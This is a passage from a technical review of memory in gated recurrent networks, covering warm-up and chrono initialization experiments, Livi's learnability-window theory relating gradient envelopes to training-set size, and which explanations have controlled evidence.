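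A slow leak could also meet this target. With 200 states, a value of 0.95 requires the states to end roughly 0.4 apart. If the time constant is 100, states that start 3 apart are still about 0.4 apart after 200 steps. Lambrechts and colleagues also tested a warmed-up network with runs of 2,000 steps, and the measure reached 1. This rules out a uniform leak with a time constant of 100, but not one with a time constant of several hundred. A value of 1 also means that every sampled state ended somewhere different, which could happen with many combinations of bistable units or with a continuum of slow states.

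They tested warm-up on the LSTM, the GRU and the minimal gated unit, a simplified GRU with one gate:

| Task | Effect of warm-up |
|---|---|
| Copy-first-input, 50, 300 and 600 steps | average error falls from above 0.5 to below 0.001 in all three cells |
| Five marked numbers in 200 steps | all three improve, but the LSTM and minimal gated unit keep a sizeable error when the last 100 steps contain no marks |
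| Maze with one bit to remember, corridor of 200 | all three find the best policy before any of them does without warm-up |
| Handwritten digits, pixels shuffled | no improvement, and the LSTM and GRU get worse |
| Shuffled digits read line by line, 72 blank lines | standard cells do better |

The copy-first-input result is strong evidence that starting weights can determine whether learning succeeds. The cells still learned the task with its fixed wait, real-valued target and single score unchanged. A spread of waits can therefore help get learning started, but it is not necessary.

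The losses on digit images suggest that a network that settles into separate states discards some of the detail it needs to combine inputs. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore also trained networks with only half of each layer warmed up. These networks were among the best on all four supervised tasks, and clearly the best on the line-by-line digits with 472 blank lines, where the network must first analyse an image and then remember the answer.

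On copy-first-input, chrono-initialized LSTMs rivalled the bistable cells when T_max matched the sequence length, and warm-up added little. In the maze, they were always among the worst cells, with or without warm-up, although the agent only had to remember one bit. Starting with a long time constant evidently doesn't make every one-bit memory easy to learn.

### How far back a finite training set can reach

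A surviving error signal is useful only if training can distinguish it from noise. In *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2026) asks how many training sequences this takes for a dependency that spans ℓ steps. The learnability window H is the largest ℓ at which the error signal, averaged over N sequences, stands out from its random fluctuations.

The calculation starts with an effective learning rate for each unit and each lag ℓ, which is the optimiser's step size multiplied by a transport factor. This factor measures how much of the error signal remains after passing back ℓ steps through the unit. It is mainly a product of gate values, with a correction for paths through the recurrent weights. Summing the magnitudes of the effective learning rates over all units gives the envelope f(ℓ).

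Averaging over more sequences reduces the noise in proportion to N^(−1/κ). For ordinary Gaussian noise κ is 2, so halving the noise takes four times as much data. When very large fluctuations are more common, κ is greater. The number of sequences needed to detect a lag is then proportional to f(ℓ)^(−κ), and the growth of the window depends on how the envelope decays:

```
exponential    f ∝ λ^ℓ               H grows as ln N / ( κ ln(1/λ) )
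power law      f ∝ ℓ^(−β)            H grows as N^( 1/(κβ) )
logarithmic    f ∝ ( ln(1+ℓ) )^(−ϑ)   ln(1+H) grows as N^( 1/(κϑ) )
```

If every unit has the same constant gate, the envelope is exponential. With κ = 2, doubling the data extends the window by 0.35 time constants, which is about one step at a gate logit of 1 and about 1,030 steps at a logit of 8. At a logit of 1, extending the window from 100 to 1,000 steps would require about 10²⁴⁵ times as much data. With a power-law envelope and β = 1, the same extension requires 100 times as much data. A logarithmic envelope would require even less, but Livi did not observe one.

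A mixture of time constants can produce a power law. If forget gates f are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of f^ℓ is exactly 1/(ℓ + 1), which at long lags is close to a power law with β = 1. This is another reason the uniform starting values of Gu and colleagues might help, although a layer with finitely many units follows the power law only up to the time constant of its slowest cell.

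Livi tested the theory on five kinds of network with 256 units. The target at each step was a noisy weighted sum of six earlier inputs, from 64 to 768 steps back. After training on 8,000 sequences, Livi froze the networks and measured their envelopes and noise on 12,000 new ones. The windows below are averages over five random seeds, calculated from these measurements for N = 25,600:

| Network | Envelope | Window in steps |
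|---|---|---|
| one constant gate | exponential, time constant about 20 | 316 |
| one gate shared by all units | exponential, time constant about 14 | 162 |
| one gate per unit | roughly a power law, β = 1.51 | 687 |
| GRU | roughly a power law, β = 0.95 | 763 |
| LSTM | between the two, closer to exponential | 768, the longest lag tested |

The LSTM's envelope decayed faster than the GRU's at long lags, but its error signal was much less noisy, so its window was at least as long. The optimiser also contributed. In the GRU, AdamW, a variant of Adam, amplified the signal from 768 steps back about three and a half times more than the signal from a few steps back.

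These results support the link between the shape of the envelope and the growth of the window, but they are weaker evidence about what networks can learn. Livi notes that a detectable signal is necessary for learning but not sufficient, and the study does not compare each window with the longest delay the network had learned to use. The measurements also come from trained networks, whose gates may already have adapted to the long delays. The GRU started with its update gate near 0.95 and the LSTM with its forget gate near 0.5, so part of the difference between them may come from the starting bias.

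The theory is still useful for comparing the two memory tasks. In a flip-flop string, an untrained network with a window of only a few steps can learn from many of the reads. In copy-first-input, it gets no usable signal until its window covers the whole sequence. Livi conjectures that training tends to slow the envelope's decay, but does not explain how.

### Which explanations have controlled evidence

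The best-tested factor is the starting bias. Tallec and Ollivier changed only the biases of an LSTM, and it then succeeded at long fixed waits where it had failed before. Gu and colleagues found the same effect on the copy task, as did Lambrechts and colleagues on copy-first-input. However, the maze results show that the same biases can be a handicap when an agent must also learn how to act.

Tallec and Ollivier's time-warping experiment is the cleanest comparison for gating itself. They trained ungated networks, networks with a constant learned leak per unit, and networks with one computed gate per unit. Each type had 64 units and was trained five times on the same kind of data. The task was again to output the previous character, but each character was repeated instead of being followed by padding. When the number of repeats varied at random, only the networks with computed gates reached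 perfect scores. The ungated networks fell behind even at moderate numbers of repeats.

That is good evidence that computed gates help a network learn to hold a value for varying times, but this task includes many short waits and scores every step. Gated networks trained on 1 to 50 repeats also fell from 100% to about 75% accuracy when characters repeated up to ten times as often. Comparing gated and ungated networks at long fixed waits, with matched starting time constants, would show whether computed gates help beyond slowing the leak.

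Two controlled comparisons suggest that the spread of waits affects whether training finds the latch. One compares the fixed and variable copy tasks, and the other comes from the bistable-cell experiments, where the GRU failed once late marks were removed. Both changed the range of waits but kept the kind of value and the scoring the same. Neither used a single bit, so a useful check would be to run the flip-flop language with one write, one read and a fixed wait between them.

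The role of reachable stable states is harder to judge. Warm-up is an intervention with a large effect, but it can change every weight, including the gate biases, so it may help by slowing the leak as well as by creating attractors. Warm-up helped in the maze and chrono initialization didn't, which gives some reason to think that stable states matter separately. But chrono also starts with the input gate nearly shut, which could explain its poor result. Repeating the warm-up with all gate parameters frozen would remove most of this ambiguity, because any new end states would then have to come mainly from feedback through the candidate.
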